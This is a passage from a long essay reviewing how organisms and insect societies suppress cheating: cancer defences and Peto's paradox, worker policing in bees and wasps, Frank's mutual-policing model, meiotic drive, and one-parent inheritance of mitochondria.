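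Howe and colleagues distinguish cancer from other cheating because a tumour normally dies with its host. They add that conditions inside a tumour keep changing, so selection there has no steady direction. They call cancer cells "short-sighted" cheats and expect them to appear where the body's defences are weakest. This limits how sophisticated a cancer can become, but that limit matters less to the animal, since a tumour can kill its host without any inherited skill at cheating.

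A few cancers have escaped this limit. Dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams have transmissible cancers, whose living cells pass from one animal to another and so outlive the body they arose in. Howe and colleagues note that these cancers do show adaptations for avoiding their hosts' defences. Aktipis and colleagues write that in some populations of soft-shell clam, up to 95% have a cancer of the blood cells in autumn.

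An animal's immune system recognises cells from another individual by their surface proteins and normally destroys them. Tasmanian devils vary so little in these proteins that they often fail to reject another devil's tumour. The facial cancer that spreads among them threatens the species, though Ågren and colleagues report that the devils seem to be evolving resistance.

### The body's defences

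The earliest defence is to repair DNA before a fault becomes permanent. Bowhead whales are enormous and live very long lives. *Insights into a long life without cancer* (Paniagua and Joyce, 2026) discusses research that attributes much of the whales' resistance to cancer to unusually good DNA repair.

If a mutation does get through, limits on division restrict how many descendants the cell can have. Chromosomes end in protective caps called telomeres, which in most cells get shorter as the cells divide. When they become critically short, the cell stops dividing. Some people inherit a variant of the gene *POT1* that lets telomeres grow longer. *POT1 tumour predisposition* explains that their cell lineages last longer, so a mutant cell can leave more descendants, which have more time to gather further mutations. These people have a higher risk of melanoma, leukaemia and several other cancers.

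A damaged cell may also kill itself. The gene *TP53* encodes p53, a protein that responds to damaged DNA. Depending on the damage, p53 can halt division while the cell makes repairs, or set off apoptosis, which is programmed cell death. More than half of human tumours have mutations in this gene, according to *A polymorphism in the tumor suppressor p53 affects aging and longevity*, and mice with no working copy develop tumours early and die young.

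The body can also remove mutant stem cells from a tissue when they differentiate, or turn into specialised cells. Stem cells renew a tissue by dividing, and some of their descendants differentiate. Many of these never divide again. Ågren and colleagues report that a wide range of tumour-promoting mutations in mammals' blood stem cells also make the cells more likely to differentiate. The mutants then leave the pool of dividing cells, and healthy stem cells replace them.

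Competition between cells replaces weak cells with stronger ones. This removes many mutants, but it cannot protect the body against a mutant that divides faster than its neighbours. Neighbouring cells can also push clumps of cancerous cells out of the tissue layer where they are growing, and immune cells attack tumours.

### Linking cheating to a personal cost

Several of these defences work because the mutation that makes a cell selfish also harms the cell. This can happen through pleiotropy, in which one gene affects more than one trait. If a gene controls both something the body needs from a cell and something the cell needs for itself, a mutation that stops the cell cooperating may also stop it thriving.

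Bentley and colleagues simulated groups that grow from one cell to about 200, after which cells keep dying and dividing. Each cell starts with a cooperative trait, which helps the group but slows the cell's own division, and a private trait, which helps the cell survive. At each division, either trait has a one in 10,000 chance of failing. A cell that loses only the cooperative trait is a cheater. A cell that loses both has no advantage over normal cells, because in this model its faster division and poorer survival cancel out.

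When the traits were independent, cheaters made up a quarter of the group by about day 25. When half of the mutations disabled both traits, cheaters took until about day 40 to reach a quarter. When all of the mutations disabled both, cheaters had still not reached a quarter by day 50.

Bentley and colleagues then let groups compete. Groups with linked traits worked well for longer and founded more new groups, so the link itself spread, even if mutations could break it, if it slightly impaired the group, or if groups set aside a germline. The link began to matter once a group went through roughly 10,000 cell divisions in its lifetime, a number a human embryo would pass within 14 rounds of division.

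An earlier model, by dos Santos and colleagues, had led to the opposite conclusion, that pleiotropy evolves only where relatedness already sustains cooperation, and then adds almost nothing. Bentley and colleagues reply that the groups in that model did not live long enough for new cheaters to do much damage. Both sides agree that linked traits reduce cheating within a group, and in both models the link fails to evolve among unrelated cells. They disagree about whether pleiotropy adds much to the effect of relatedness, and the newer model seems more relevant to a body that lives for decades.

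Cancer research provides the best examples of such links. The retinoblastoma gene restrains cell division, and losing it tends to trigger apoptosis, so a cell that loses it must usually acquire another mutation that keeps it alive before it can start a tumour. Overactive *ras* genes drive a cell to multiply but can also make it senescent, meaning that it permanently stops dividing. Ågren and colleagues add that in plants, too, a gene called *RBR1* links excess division to cell death.

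### Why several layers matter

Suppose a cell needs three particular mutations to become cancerous, and each has a one in a million chance of occurring in any given cell, independently of the others. In a body of 10 trillion (10¹³) cells:

| Mutations a cell must have | Cells in the body that have them |
|---|---|
| One particular mutation | 10 million |
| Two particular mutations | 10 |
| All three | 0.00001, or one cell in every 100,000 bodies |

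If a single mutation were enough to cause cancer, nobody could survive. If two were needed, every body would still have about ten cancerous cells, but requiring a third makes cancer very rare.

Real cancers are much more common than this because mutant cells multiply. Suppose each cell with the first mutation grows into a clone of 1,000 before any of them acquires the second, and each cell with two mutations does the same. The body then has 10 billion cells with the first mutation. About 10,000 of them acquire the second and grow into 10 million, of which ten acquire the third. Every body would then have ten cancerous cells, whereas without this growth only one body in 100,000 would have any. If each clone were limited to ten cells, one body in 1,000 would have a cancerous cell. Limits on division therefore protect the body even though they don't prevent mutations.

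A mutation early in life can have a similar effect without giving the cell any advantage. If one of the three mutations occurs in one cell of a 1,000-cell embryo, about 10 billion adult cells may inherit it, and the chance that some cell acquires the other two rises to 1%. *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* (Compton, Harris and colleagues, 2023) calls these "jackpot" mutations and suggests that species with long pregnancies may get less cancer partly because they prevent such mutations.

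One mutation can also make others more likely. If the first disables DNA repair and makes the other two each ten times as likely, the overall risk rises a hundredfold. Losing p53 is especially harmful because it weakens several defences. Cancers also differ in how many mutations they need. Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, cite estimates of between one and ten in humans and about four in dogs.

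### Peto's paradox

If every cell carried the same risk, large animals would get far more cancer than small ones. In 1977 the epidemiologist Richard Peto observed that humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, but do not get nearly that much more cancer. This is known as Peto's paradox. Within a species, however, cancer does increase with size. Taller people get more cancer (Lynch 2025, *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*), and larger dog breeds have higher death rates from it.

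Many biologists later took the paradox to mean that cancer does not increase with body size across species at all. *Cancer risk across mammals*, which covered 191 species, supported that view. Two studies in early 2025 used much of the same zoo and aquarium data and found an increase.

*Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), the published version of the 2023 work by Compton and others, drew on 16,049 post-mortem examinations of animals from 292 species. Malignant tumours were more common in species with a larger adult mass, but only after the researchers controlled for length of gestation, since species with longer pregnancies tend to get less cancer. In the 2023 version, each tenfold increase in mass added 0.68 percentage points to the share of animals with a malignant tumour and 3.8 points to the share with any tumour, benign or malignant.

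Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, analysed 263 species and modelled the number of tumours directly instead of the proportion of animals affected. They found that malignant tumours were more common in larger species, both among birds and mammals and among amphibians and reptiles, and concluded that the paradox is false.

Peto's paradox is false only in its later form, which says that cancer prevalence does not rise with body size. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, points out that prevalence in Butler and colleagues' results rises from about 2.5% to 7% over a roughly 3,000-fold range of body mass. If 2.5% of the animals in a small species had cancer and every cell carried the same risk, 92% would have it in a species 100 times as heavy. Peto asked why cancer prevalence does not rise this steeply,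 and the small rise in Butler and colleagues' results does not answer that question. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *Paradoxical indeed*.

Even the slight rise in cancer with body mass is uncertain. Dujon and colleagues reanalysed several of the collections and found that malignant tumours became more common with body mass in mammals, while deaths from cancer became slightly less common, possibly because larger animals survive larger tumours or zoos take better care of them. When they shuffled the numbers of examinations among species, keeping each species' cancer rate the same, the increase in malignant tumours remained statistically significant in 42 of 50 runs. Many species had only a few dozen examinations, and captivity may cause cancers that wild animals would not get. Dujon and colleagues consider the paradox unresolved, but they expect better data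 to show that large species get less cancer than their cell numbers predict.

Species also differ for reasons unrelated to size. In the data for *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates*, 63% of ferrets had a tumour when they died, compared with less than 0.4% of black-footed penguins.

### How large animals keep their risk down

Part of the explanation is that long-lived animals accumulate mutations more slowly. *From mice to humans* reports that, among 16 mammal species, gut cells from the long-lived ones gained far fewer mutations a year. By the end of a typical life, the number of mutations per cell was similar in all 16. This offsets the risk from a long life but not from a large body, because an elephant still has many more cells that could become cancerous.

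Small improvements can also offset the added risk of having more cells, because their effects multiply. In the three-mutation example, a body with 1,000 times as many cells would have the same risk if each mutation were one-tenth as likely. It could also have the same risk if cancer needed a fourth mutation that one cell in 1,000 acquires.

Elephants have about 20 extra copies of *TP53*. *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* reports that when DNA is damaged, elephant cells kill themselves more readily than human cells do. Cells from people with one faulty copy of the gene, who are prone to cancer, do so less readily than other human cells, so the tendency rises with the number of working copies. Elephant cells may also be good at pausing for repairs. *Enhanced sensitivity, robust p21 activation, and sustained DNA repair responses* found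 that they strongly activate a protein that stops cells dividing, and continue to repair a severe kind of DNA damage.

Elephants still get tumours. Compton, Vincze and colleagues report that about 41% of the Asian elephants in two collections had tumours, but far fewer had malignant ones. Estimates of the malignant tumour rate range from 0.4% to 14.6%, so the animals' resistance is hard to measure. None of 35 African elephants had a malignant tumour, but a group that small would have none about one time in six even if the true rate were 5%.

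Butler and colleagues argue that birds and mammals whose body size evolved quickly also evolved better defences. In their model, rapid size evolution lowers the Asian elephant's expected rate of malignant tumours by 56%, to that of an animal a tenth of its size. *Divergent understandings in comparative oncology* (Compton, Boddy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data with a different statistical method and found no such association. Compton, Boddy and colleagues also object that the measure of size evolution doesn't distinguish lineages that shrank quickly from those that grew quickly, although a shrinking lineage might inherit strong defences and a growing one might not yet have them.

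The extra *TP53* copies may not have evolved to suppress cancer. In *The Elephant and the Spandrel*, Compton, Ågren and colleagues (2024) argue that selection favoured better maintenance of the whole body, with less cancer as a by-product. *TP53* also contributes to embryonic development in mice, regeneration in flatworms and the removal of damaged germ cells in flies. A large animal needs more cell divisions to grow up, so mutations would threaten its development long before it developed tumours in old age. This argument makes it harder to infer that cheating drove the evolution of any particular defence, but experiments such as those on mice without p53 still show that the defences work.

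### What suppression costs

Tissues need cell division to heal and renew themselves, so a defence that prevents division or kills cells can also wear tissues out. The clearest evidence comes from mice with altered versions of the gene p53. Mice in which p53 is constantly overactive get less cancer but die sooner, and *Cancer: A disease at the crossroads of trade-offs* reports that their tissues waste away early. *The Guardian of the Genome Revisited* reports that mice with a weak human variant of p53 got more cancer but showed signs of ageing later. It also mentions a patient who aged early and had a mutation in *MDM2*, a gene that normally restrains p53.

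Stronger cancer suppression does not always shorten life. "Super-p53" mice have an extra copy of the p53 gene under its normal controls, so it acts only when needed. *Balancing DNA repair to prevent ageing and cancer* reports that they get less cancer and live as long as ordinary mice. Mice that also have an extra copy of *Arf*, another tumour-suppressing gene, live longer. Much of the harm from cancer defences therefore seems to come from acting against cells that pose no threat. If only one damaged cell in 10,000 would become cancerous, a defence that kills every damaged cell destroys 9,999 harmless ones for each dangerous one. Allowing time for repair first can spare most of those harmless cells.

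Studies of laboratory mice may also miss drawbacks that matter in the wild, where animals have to find food and escape predators. Dujon and colleagues suggest that predators might prevent prey species from evolving stronger defences against cancer if those defences made the prey easier to catch.

Even a well-targeted defence can use up cells the body needs. Hair gets its colour from pigment cells, which stem cells in the follicle replace. *Antagonistic stem cell fates under stress govern decisions between hair greying and melanoma* found that, in mice, a break through both strands of these stem cells' DNA makes them differentiate. The follicle then loses them for good, and the hair turns grey. This protects the mouse against melanoma, because the damaged cells can no longer multiply. Some cancer-causing chemicals block the response, so stem cells with broken DNA stay in the follicle and keep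 dividing.

Limits on cell division can be too strict as well as too loose. Some variants of the gene *POT1* lengthen telomeres and raise the risk of cancer, while others shorten them and can lead to pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs.

Selection therefore favours more protection only when it increases reproduction. Suppose cancer kills 2% of a small species before they breed, and a new defence halves that but reduces the number of offspring by 3%. If the species would produce 100 offspring without cancer, it produces 98 with cancer and would produce 96 with the defence, so selection removes the defence. In a larger species that loses 20% of its animals to cancer before they breed, the same defence would raise the number from 80 to 87. Cancers that appear after an animal has finished breeding have little effect on selection, which is one reason they are so common in old age.

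## How insect workers and genomes enforce cooperation between members with different interests

The cells of a body start out as copies of one another, so its defences mainly have to deal with mutants. Honeybee workers differ genetically from the start, with an average relatedness of only about 0.3. This gives many of them a reason to lay their own eggs, but almost none do while the queen is alive.

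### How much restraint relatedness explains

A worker who lays eggs does little other work, so the colony rears fewer young. Suppose e workers lay eggs and w workers do the colony's work. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that one more worker gains by switching to laying if

(1/e)(rs − rm) > (1/w)(rf + rm)

Here rs is a worker's relatedness to her own sons, rm to the average male that the colony rears, and rf to her sisters. The left side is her gain, because her sons take about 1/e of the places that average males would have had. The right side is her loss. Without her labour, the colony's output falls by about 1/w, so it rears fewer young queens and males. As more workers lay, the gain shrinks and the loss grows. They balance when the share of workers laying eggs is

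e/(e + w) = (rs − rm)/(rf + rs)

Workers in a large colony would lay almost all the male eggs if nothing stopped them. Each male would then contribute more to later generations, because he would have descendants through his worker daughters as well as his queen daughters. The formula accounts for this by setting a worker's relatedness to her sons at 1 instead of the usual 0.5. Most of the colony's other males would be her nephews, and on this scale she would be as closely related to them as to her sisters.

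| Males the queen mates with | Relatedness among workers | Calculation | Workers that should lay eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25/1.75 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5/1.5 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.7/1.3 | 54% |

Colonies without a queen provide a test. If a honeybee colony loses its queen and does not replace her, the workers stop eating one another's eggs and rear a last batch of males before the colony dies out. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) report that the share of workers with active ovaries in such colonies peaked at 36% a month after the queen's removal, compared with 0.07% in colonies with a queen. Laying does less harm in a queenless colony because it has no young queens to rear, and *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies* (Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues, 2004) predicts that 70% of its workers should lay. In a review published after their 2006 study, Ratnieks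 and Wenseleers instead describe the 36% as close to the predicted 54%, which is the prediction for a colony that still has a queen.

Queenless honeybees therefore show more restraint than the model predicts. The model assumes that a colony's output falls in proportion to the share of workers laying eggs. It would match the observed 36% if laying did more damage, reducing output by about a third when a tenth of the workers laid. On that assumption, the model predicts that about 22% of workers would still lay in a colony with a queen but no policing. That is about 300 times the actual share, so relatedness can account for only a small part of the honeybee's restraint.

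### Egg-eating and acquiescence

Honeybee workers suppress one another's reproduction mainly by eating each other's eggs. In *Male Production*, Ratnieks describes how he and a colleague discovered this in 1989. They used forceps to move eggs into cells in other hives and checked which ones survived. After a day, 45% of the queens' eggs remained, but only 0.7% of the workers' eggs did.

In a small colony, such as a bumblebee's, the queen can police the workers herself. One queen could not check the eggs of up to 50,000 honeybee workers, but the workers can check each other's, because a larger colony has more workers to find eggs as well as to lay them. In some ants, workers attack the egg-layer instead, which can make her ovaries shrink.

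A worker whose egg is eaten can still lay another, but she gives up useful labour and gets almost no sons in return. Over many generations, selection has therefore favoured workers that leave their ovaries inactive when a queen is present. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When Resistance Is Useless*, call this restraint acquiescence. It does not require a worker to foresee that her eggs would be eaten.

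In their model, laying never pays if a worker's egg is less likely to survive, relative to a queen's egg, than

(1 + 4r) × q/n

where n is the number of workers and q is the number of male eggs the queen lays for each one that a laying worker lays. For honeybees, Wenseleers and colleagues use r = 0.3, n = 35,000 and q = 25. The threshold is then about 0.16%, so policing has to destroy more than 99.8% of workers' eggs before every worker does best by not laying. Larger colonies need stricter policing, because one worker's labour makes less difference to them.

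Real policing seems to fall short of the effectiveness the model requires. In honeybees, it has been measured at about 98.4% effective, and at that level nearly half the workers in the model lay eggs. The mismatch probably comes from the value of q. Workers lay about 7% of a colony's male eggs, and if 0.07% of 35,000 workers have active ovaries, only about 25 workers produce them. The queen must then lay over 300 times as many male eggs as each of these workers. With that value of q, policing needs to be only about 98% effective, slightly below the measured level. The model can therefore explain why so few honeybee workers lay eggs, but only if those that do lay produce very few.

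Wenseleers and Ratnieks tested the idea more directly by comparing ten species, nine wasps and the honeybee. Five of them show the pattern:

| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, queen absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 30% |
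| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Tree wasp | 0.68 | 92.2% | 9.3% | 14% |
| Asian paper wasp | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32% | 26% |

Across all ten species, fewer workers had active ovaries where policing was more effective, even after Wenseleers and Ratnieks allowed for shared ancestry between the species. In colonies with a queen, more closely related workers were more likely to have active ovaries, the opposite of what we would expect if relatedness were the main restraint. In queenless colonies, more closely related workers were less likely to have active ovaries, as Hamilton's rule predicts.

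Ten species is a small sample, and policing tends to be stricter where relatedness is low, so the effects of policing and relatedness are hard to separate by comparing species. Comparing colonies of the same species with and without a queen gives stronger evidence, because losing the queen ends policing without changing how closely the existing workers are related. About a third of Asian paper wasp workers have active ovaries even with a queen present, and policing in that species is weak. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the queen's scent suppresses the workers' ovaries. Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues think workers use the scent to tell whether there is a queen and then respond in their own interests.

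Acquiescence may eventually become irreversible. In several ant genera, including *Solenopsis* and *Pheidole*, workers have lost their ovaries. Nobody knows whether their ancestors policed one another, so the loss could have had a cause other than policing.

### Controlling who becomes a queen

Larvae can cheat too. A female is more closely related to her own offspring than to her sisters' offspring, so she generally does better, in evolutionary terms, by developing into a queen than into a worker. If larvae could control their own development, the share that should become queens is

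(1 − rf)/(1 + rm)

If all the males are the queen's sons, rm is 0.25, and the share is 20% when the queen mates once and 56% when she mates ten times. Only about 0.01% of female honeybee larvae actually become queens, which is enough for the few swarms a colony produces each year.

Workers use food to control which larvae become queens. They feed royal jelly to the larvae in a few large cells, while those in ordinary cells get too little food to develop into queens. In the stingless bee genus *Melipona*, workers cannot control a larva's development this way, because queens and workers are the same size and grow up in identical sealed cells. Between 5% and 14% of the females become queens, and the workers kill the surplus.

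*Melipona* workers have a relatedness of about 0.75, much higher than that of honeybees, yet their colonies waste far more larvae. The difference depends on who controls the food. Ågren, Davies and Foster suggest that the size difference between queens and workers, a defining feature of the most advanced insect societies, can evolve as a form of enforcement.

Underfeeding a larva usually prevents it from becoming a queen, so workers do not have to catch it cheating later. Egg-eating, by contrast, does not stop a worker from laying an egg, though the egg will probably be eaten.

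### Frank's model of mutual policing

Steven Frank asked when policing should evolve in groups generally. In *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* (1995), he concludes that complex societies need members to police one another, because self-restraint among relatives is not enough for such societies to evolve. He sets out the model in more detail in *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation* (2003).

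Each individual has a level of selfishness, z, and puts an effort, a, into policing others, at a cost of c per unit. The averages in its group are z̄ and ā. If being selfish costs nothing in itself, the individual's fitness is

w = (1 − ca) × [ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄] × [1 − (1 − ā)z̄]

The term (1 − ca) is what the individual has left after contributing to policing. The middle term is the individual's share of the group's resources. Policing ensures that a fraction ā of these resources is divided equally, and the members compete for the rest in proportion to their selfishness. The last term is the group's success, which falls as unrepressed selfishness increases.

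Without policing, the equation reduces to (z/z̄)(1 − z̄). A more selfish individual takes a larger share, but its relatives tend to be more selfish too, which reduces the total. These effects balance when selfishness reaches 1 − r, and everyone's fitness is then r. Policing can spread from this starting point if r < 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it spreads when r is below 0.8:

| | r = 0.3 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
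| Selfishness without policing (1 − r) | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Fitness without policing (r) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Gain per unit of policing, r(1 − r) | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Cost per unit of policing, cr | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Does policing spread? | Yes | No |

The gain from policing depends on how much selfishness it can repress and how much of the benefit goes to the policing individual and its relatives. Close relatives already restrain themselves, so policing them achieves little. In the less related group, selfishness destroys 70% of what the group could produce, so policing is worthwhile even when it takes a lot of resources.

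Policing also reduces fitness less in that group, because a member whose fitness is only 0.3 has less to lose. El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010), in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, question this assumption. When they relaxed it, selection favoured policing only at intermediate relatedness. In the example, if a unit of policing always reduced fitness by 0.2, the gain of r(1 − r) would exceed that loss only when r was between about 0.28 and 0.72. At lower r, too little of the benefit reaches the individual's relatives, and at higher r there is too little selfishness to repress.

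El Mouden and colleagues also found that complete policing does not evolve if it cannot undo all the harm that selfishness causes. Large groups and competition among relatives make policing less likely to evolve. But once policing exists, it can persist in conditions where it would not have spread.

Frank's model also suggests that policing can make members more selfish. If selfishness has no drawback for a member, selection favours putting more effort into it as policing becomes stricter, because some of that effort goes into evading the policing. If policing then suddenly stopped, the group would do worse than one that had never been policed. Frank compares such a group to a deep-sea fish, adapted to high pressure, that explodes at the surface. When selfishness does have a drawback, strict policing can instead reduce it, as in the honeybee, where a worker that lays eggs does less work.

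In an extended version of the model, small differences in strength or resources between members lead the stronger ones to do nearly all the policing, because it uses a smaller share of what they have. This resembles small insect colonies, where the queen often does the policing.

### Why workers police

El Mouden and colleagues' result about large groups makes it surprising that honeybees police so thoroughly. In Frank's main model, an individual gains from policing only by making its group more productive. A honeybee worker can also gain by eating another worker's egg, which leaves room for one of the queen's sons, who may be more closely related to her. On the usual scale, a worker's relatedness to her own sons is 0.5 and to the queen's sons 0.25. Her relatedness to another worker's son averages 0.375 if the queen mated once, 0.25 if she mated twice and 0.15 if she mated ten times. A honeybee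 worker should therefore favour her own sons first, then the queen's, and then those of other workers, which gives her a reason both to lay eggs and to eat other workers' eggs.

If this relatedness hypothesis is right, workers should produce few males in species where they are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, tested this prediction in 50 species of ants, bees and wasps and found no significant link between relatedness and who produced the males. If anything, the trend was opposite to the prediction. In 30 of the 43 species where workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, workers still produced less than a tenth of the males. Hammond and Keller conclude that policing evolves largely because egg-laying by workers makes colonies less efficient,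 whatever the workers' relatedness.

Two years later, Wenseleers and Ratnieks published a survey of 109 species that reached the opposite conclusion. Ratnieks summarises the results in *Male Production*. Among the 90 species with data on male parentage, workers' sons made up an average of 14% of males in the 75 where workers were more closely related to one another's sons, but only 0.14% in the 15 where they were more closely related to the queen's sons. Researchers had looked for worker policing in 41 species. They found it in all seven where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, but in only seven of the other 34.

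The results may differ partly because of the choice of species. Only seven of Hammond and Keller's 50 species were left in the group where relatedness is predicted to favour policing, compared with 15 in the later survey. Hammond and Keller calculated that their best analysis had a little over a 60% chance of detecting a moderate effect, so they could easily have missed one. The later survey is better evidence that relatedness matters.

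This does not show that relatedness is the only reason workers police one another. *Evolution of worker policing* (2016) objects that biologists count policing as support for the relatedness hypothesis in species whose queens mate several times, but explain it in other ways in species whose queens mate once. Workers police in about a fifth of the once-mated species studied, including the European hornet, whose workers destroy nearly all of one another's eggs. Egg-laying by workers also reduces colony output considerably in some species. Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues report that queenless nests of one paper wasp produced half as much as nests of the same size with a queen.

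Policing by queens can explain many of the cases that puzzled Hammond and Keller. A queen is related to her own sons by 0.5 and to her daughters' sons by 0.25, so she gains by eating workers' eggs however often she has mated. In the 109-species survey, queen policing occurred in most of the species where relatedness gave workers no reason to police one another. A colony can therefore have few workers' sons even if the workers would gain by rearing them.

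Comparisons within species give mixed support for the relatedness hypothesis. In the wasp *Dolichovespula saxonica*, workers police one another only when their mother has mated more than once, as the hypothesis predicts. Hammond and Keller list four ant species that do not fit it. Workers in three of these adjust the colony's sex ratio according to relatedness, so they can apparently detect differences in relatedness but don't use them to decide which males to rear.

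Another proposal was that workers eat one another's eggs for hygiene, because those eggs are often dead. Experiments ruled this out for honeybees by showing that workers do not eat dead eggs laid by the queen.

### How cheaters evade policing

In some honeybee lines, which biologists call anarchistic, workers lay eggs that other workers do not remove, possibly because the eggs carry a chemical imitation of the queen's mark. Hendrycks's objection to loyalty tests applies here, because workers remove only the eggs they recognise as one another's, so policing favours workers whose eggs escape recognition.

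Workers can also lay eggs where nobody polices them. Some workers of two Asian honeybee species, *Apis florea* and *Apis cerana*, lay in unrelated queenless colonies, where the resident workers have stopped eating eggs. In bumblebees, the queen polices the workers, and they sometimes kill her.

The most damaging case is the Cape honeybee of southern Africa. Its workers can produce daughters without mating, so a worker can found a line of near-copies of herself. Some of these workers enter colonies of a neighbouring subspecies, *Apis mellifera scutellata*, and lay eggs that the host workers do not remove. The parasites do little work, and their eggs accumulate, several to a cell. The colony can collapse as more of its bees lay eggs and fewer gather food. Ågren and colleagues write that such lineages can "devastate apiaries".

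Most cheaters in a honeybee colony can produce only sons, and their offspring depend on the colony for food. The Cape parasites produce daughters that can cheat in turn and move on to other colonies, much as the transmissible cancers of dogs and Tasmanian devils spread to new hosts. Because the parasites are near-copies of one another, the whole lineage benefits when it exploits its hosts, but this similarity does not make them cooperate with those hosts.

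Other forms of evasion have little effect because the cheaters reproduce poorly. In the stingless bee *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, some larvae in worker cells become dwarf queens, although their small food supply would normally make them workers. Worker cells are so numerous that dwarf queens make up 86% of the queens reared, but they head only 22% of colonies. Workers kill most of them, and the survivors lay fewer eggs than normal queens. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks estimate that a dwarf queen is only about 4.6% as likely as a normal queen to head a colony. As a result, only 0.6% of females in worker cells become dwarf queens.

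### Fair meiosis and the silencing of selfish genes

Most animals have two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives each copy a 50% chance of ending up in any one of them. Neither copy can then gain at the other's expense, so each is passed on more often only if the animal has more offspring. Frank compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose fair rules because they don't know what position they will have in society.

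A gene with meiotic drive gets into more than half of an animal's eggs or sperm, for example by destroying those that carry the other copy. If a driving gene gets into 90% of an animal's sperm but reduces its offspring from 100 to 80, the gene reaches 72 offspring instead of 50, so it can spread. A gene on a different chromosome still reaches only half of the offspring, so it reaches 40 instead of 50. Selection would favour a mutation there that stopped the drive, because it would reach 50 offspring again.

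Nearly every gene outside the driver's own chromosome is in this position. In the 1970s, the biologist Egbert Leigh called the genome a "parliament of genes", in which the majority suppresses small groups that gain by harming the rest. This works even if the genes are unrelated, as long as they depend on the same body and so all lose when it has fewer offspring.

Transposable elements are good evidence of how quickly suppression can evolve. Geneticists detected one of these elements, the P element, in American fruit flies in the 1970s, because crosses with females that lacked it produced defective offspring. In less than 40 years, American populations of the fly evolved a way to silence it with small RNA molecules. The element has since entered a related species, *Drosophila simulans*, in which it causes sterility and deformities. Several strains already appear able to silence it.

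Silencing can also fail. The alpine plant *Arabis alpina* seems to have lost effective control over one class of transposable elements, and its genome now contains more DNA derived from such elements than related species have in their entire genomes. Even where silencing works, it does not necessarily remove the copies an element has already made, which helps explain how such elements can make up half of human DNA without destroying the body.

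Selection favours suppressing a selfish genetic element only when the element does more harm than suppressing it would. Researchers are trying to build artificial gene drives that would spread through mosquitoes and stop them from carrying malaria or dengue, but theory and experiments suggest that the mosquitoes could easily evolve suppressors. According to Ågren and colleagues, the most promising drives are those that mutations cannot easily suppress or that do the mosquitoes little harm. We should therefore expect genomes to contain many selfish elements that are too harmless to be worth suppressing.

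### Mitochondria from one parent

If both sex cells passed on mitochondria when they fused, a mitochondrion that copied itself faster but harmed the cell could spread into new lineages at every fusion. Inheriting mitochondria from only one parent prevents this. Much like a single-cell bottleneck, it keeps different lineages of mitochondria from mixing, so a harmful one stays in a family that leaves fewer descendants.

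Ågren and colleagues modelled early complex cells whose two sex cells were the same size. In the model, fusion strongly favoured selfish mitochondria, and their spread then favoured genes in the nucleus that restricted mitochondrial inheritance to one parent. Indirect evidence from the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* suggests that this kind of defence may have evolved more than once. The alga inherits its mitochondria from the parent of the "minus" mating type and its chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis, from the "plus" parent. It uses different mechanisms to eliminate the other parent's mitochondria and chloroplasts, which would make sense if selfish mitochondria and selfish chloroplasts had each led to a separate defence. Ågren and colleagues accept that other factors may have contributed.

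One-parent inheritance also creates a new conflict, because it allows mitochondrial genes for male sterility to spread in plants. Nuclear genes, which do pass through pollen, then evolve to restore fertility, and this can hide the conflict. In the monkey flower *Mimulus guttatus*, male sterility rarely appears in natural populations, but it appears when researchers cross the plant with a related species, because some hybrids inherit the mitochondrial gene without the nuclear gene that suppresses it.

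Insects have a similar conflict with *Wolbachia*, bacteria that mothers pass on through their eggs. In the great eggfly butterfly, *Wolbachia* can kill so many male embryos that only a few percent of the population are male. A nuclear gene that keeps the males alive can then spread within a few generations.

### Is enforcement enough for a major transition?

Ågren and colleagues conclude from cases like these that enforcement is central to cooperation at every level of life. Because the known examples come from places where biologists have looked for enforcement, they also built six mathematical models, for systems ranging from early replicating molecules to partnerships between species. Enforcement evolved in all six under a wide range of conditions, though it could fail to evolve or be less effective when enforcement itself greatly reduced fitness. They add that biologists probably underestimate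 enforcement, because the most effective kinds leave almost no cheating to observe.

This last point is reasonable, and both the queenless honeybee colonies and the monkey flower crosses support it. But the general claim is partly a matter of definition. Ågren and colleagues count both choosing a better partner and a damaged cell killing itself as enforcement. With a definition that broad, a cooperative system with no enforcement would be surprising. Some of these mechanisms also depend on the factors that enforcement supposedly competes with. For example, a cell's suicide can evolve only because the surrounding cells carry the same genes, as Ågren and colleagues acknowledge.

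In insects, the evidence favours the opposing view, that enforcement cannot by itself produce a major transition. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, whose work helped show that modern workers cooperate under coercion, find little evidence that coercion mattered when insect societies began. Today's sophisticated forms of coercion make sense only in an existing society. They also point out that a daughter passes on as many genes by rearing full siblings as by rearing her own offspring, if she can raise equal numbers of either, so selection would rarely have opposed coercion. If coercion had been enough to start a society, societies should be more common. The mathematical model in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* supports the usual alternative, that single mating favoured workers who gave up reproduction to help their siblings.

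The history of multicellular life supports the same conclusion. Ågren and colleagues themselves note that organisms whose cells cannot live apart have evolved only where groups form from a single clone.

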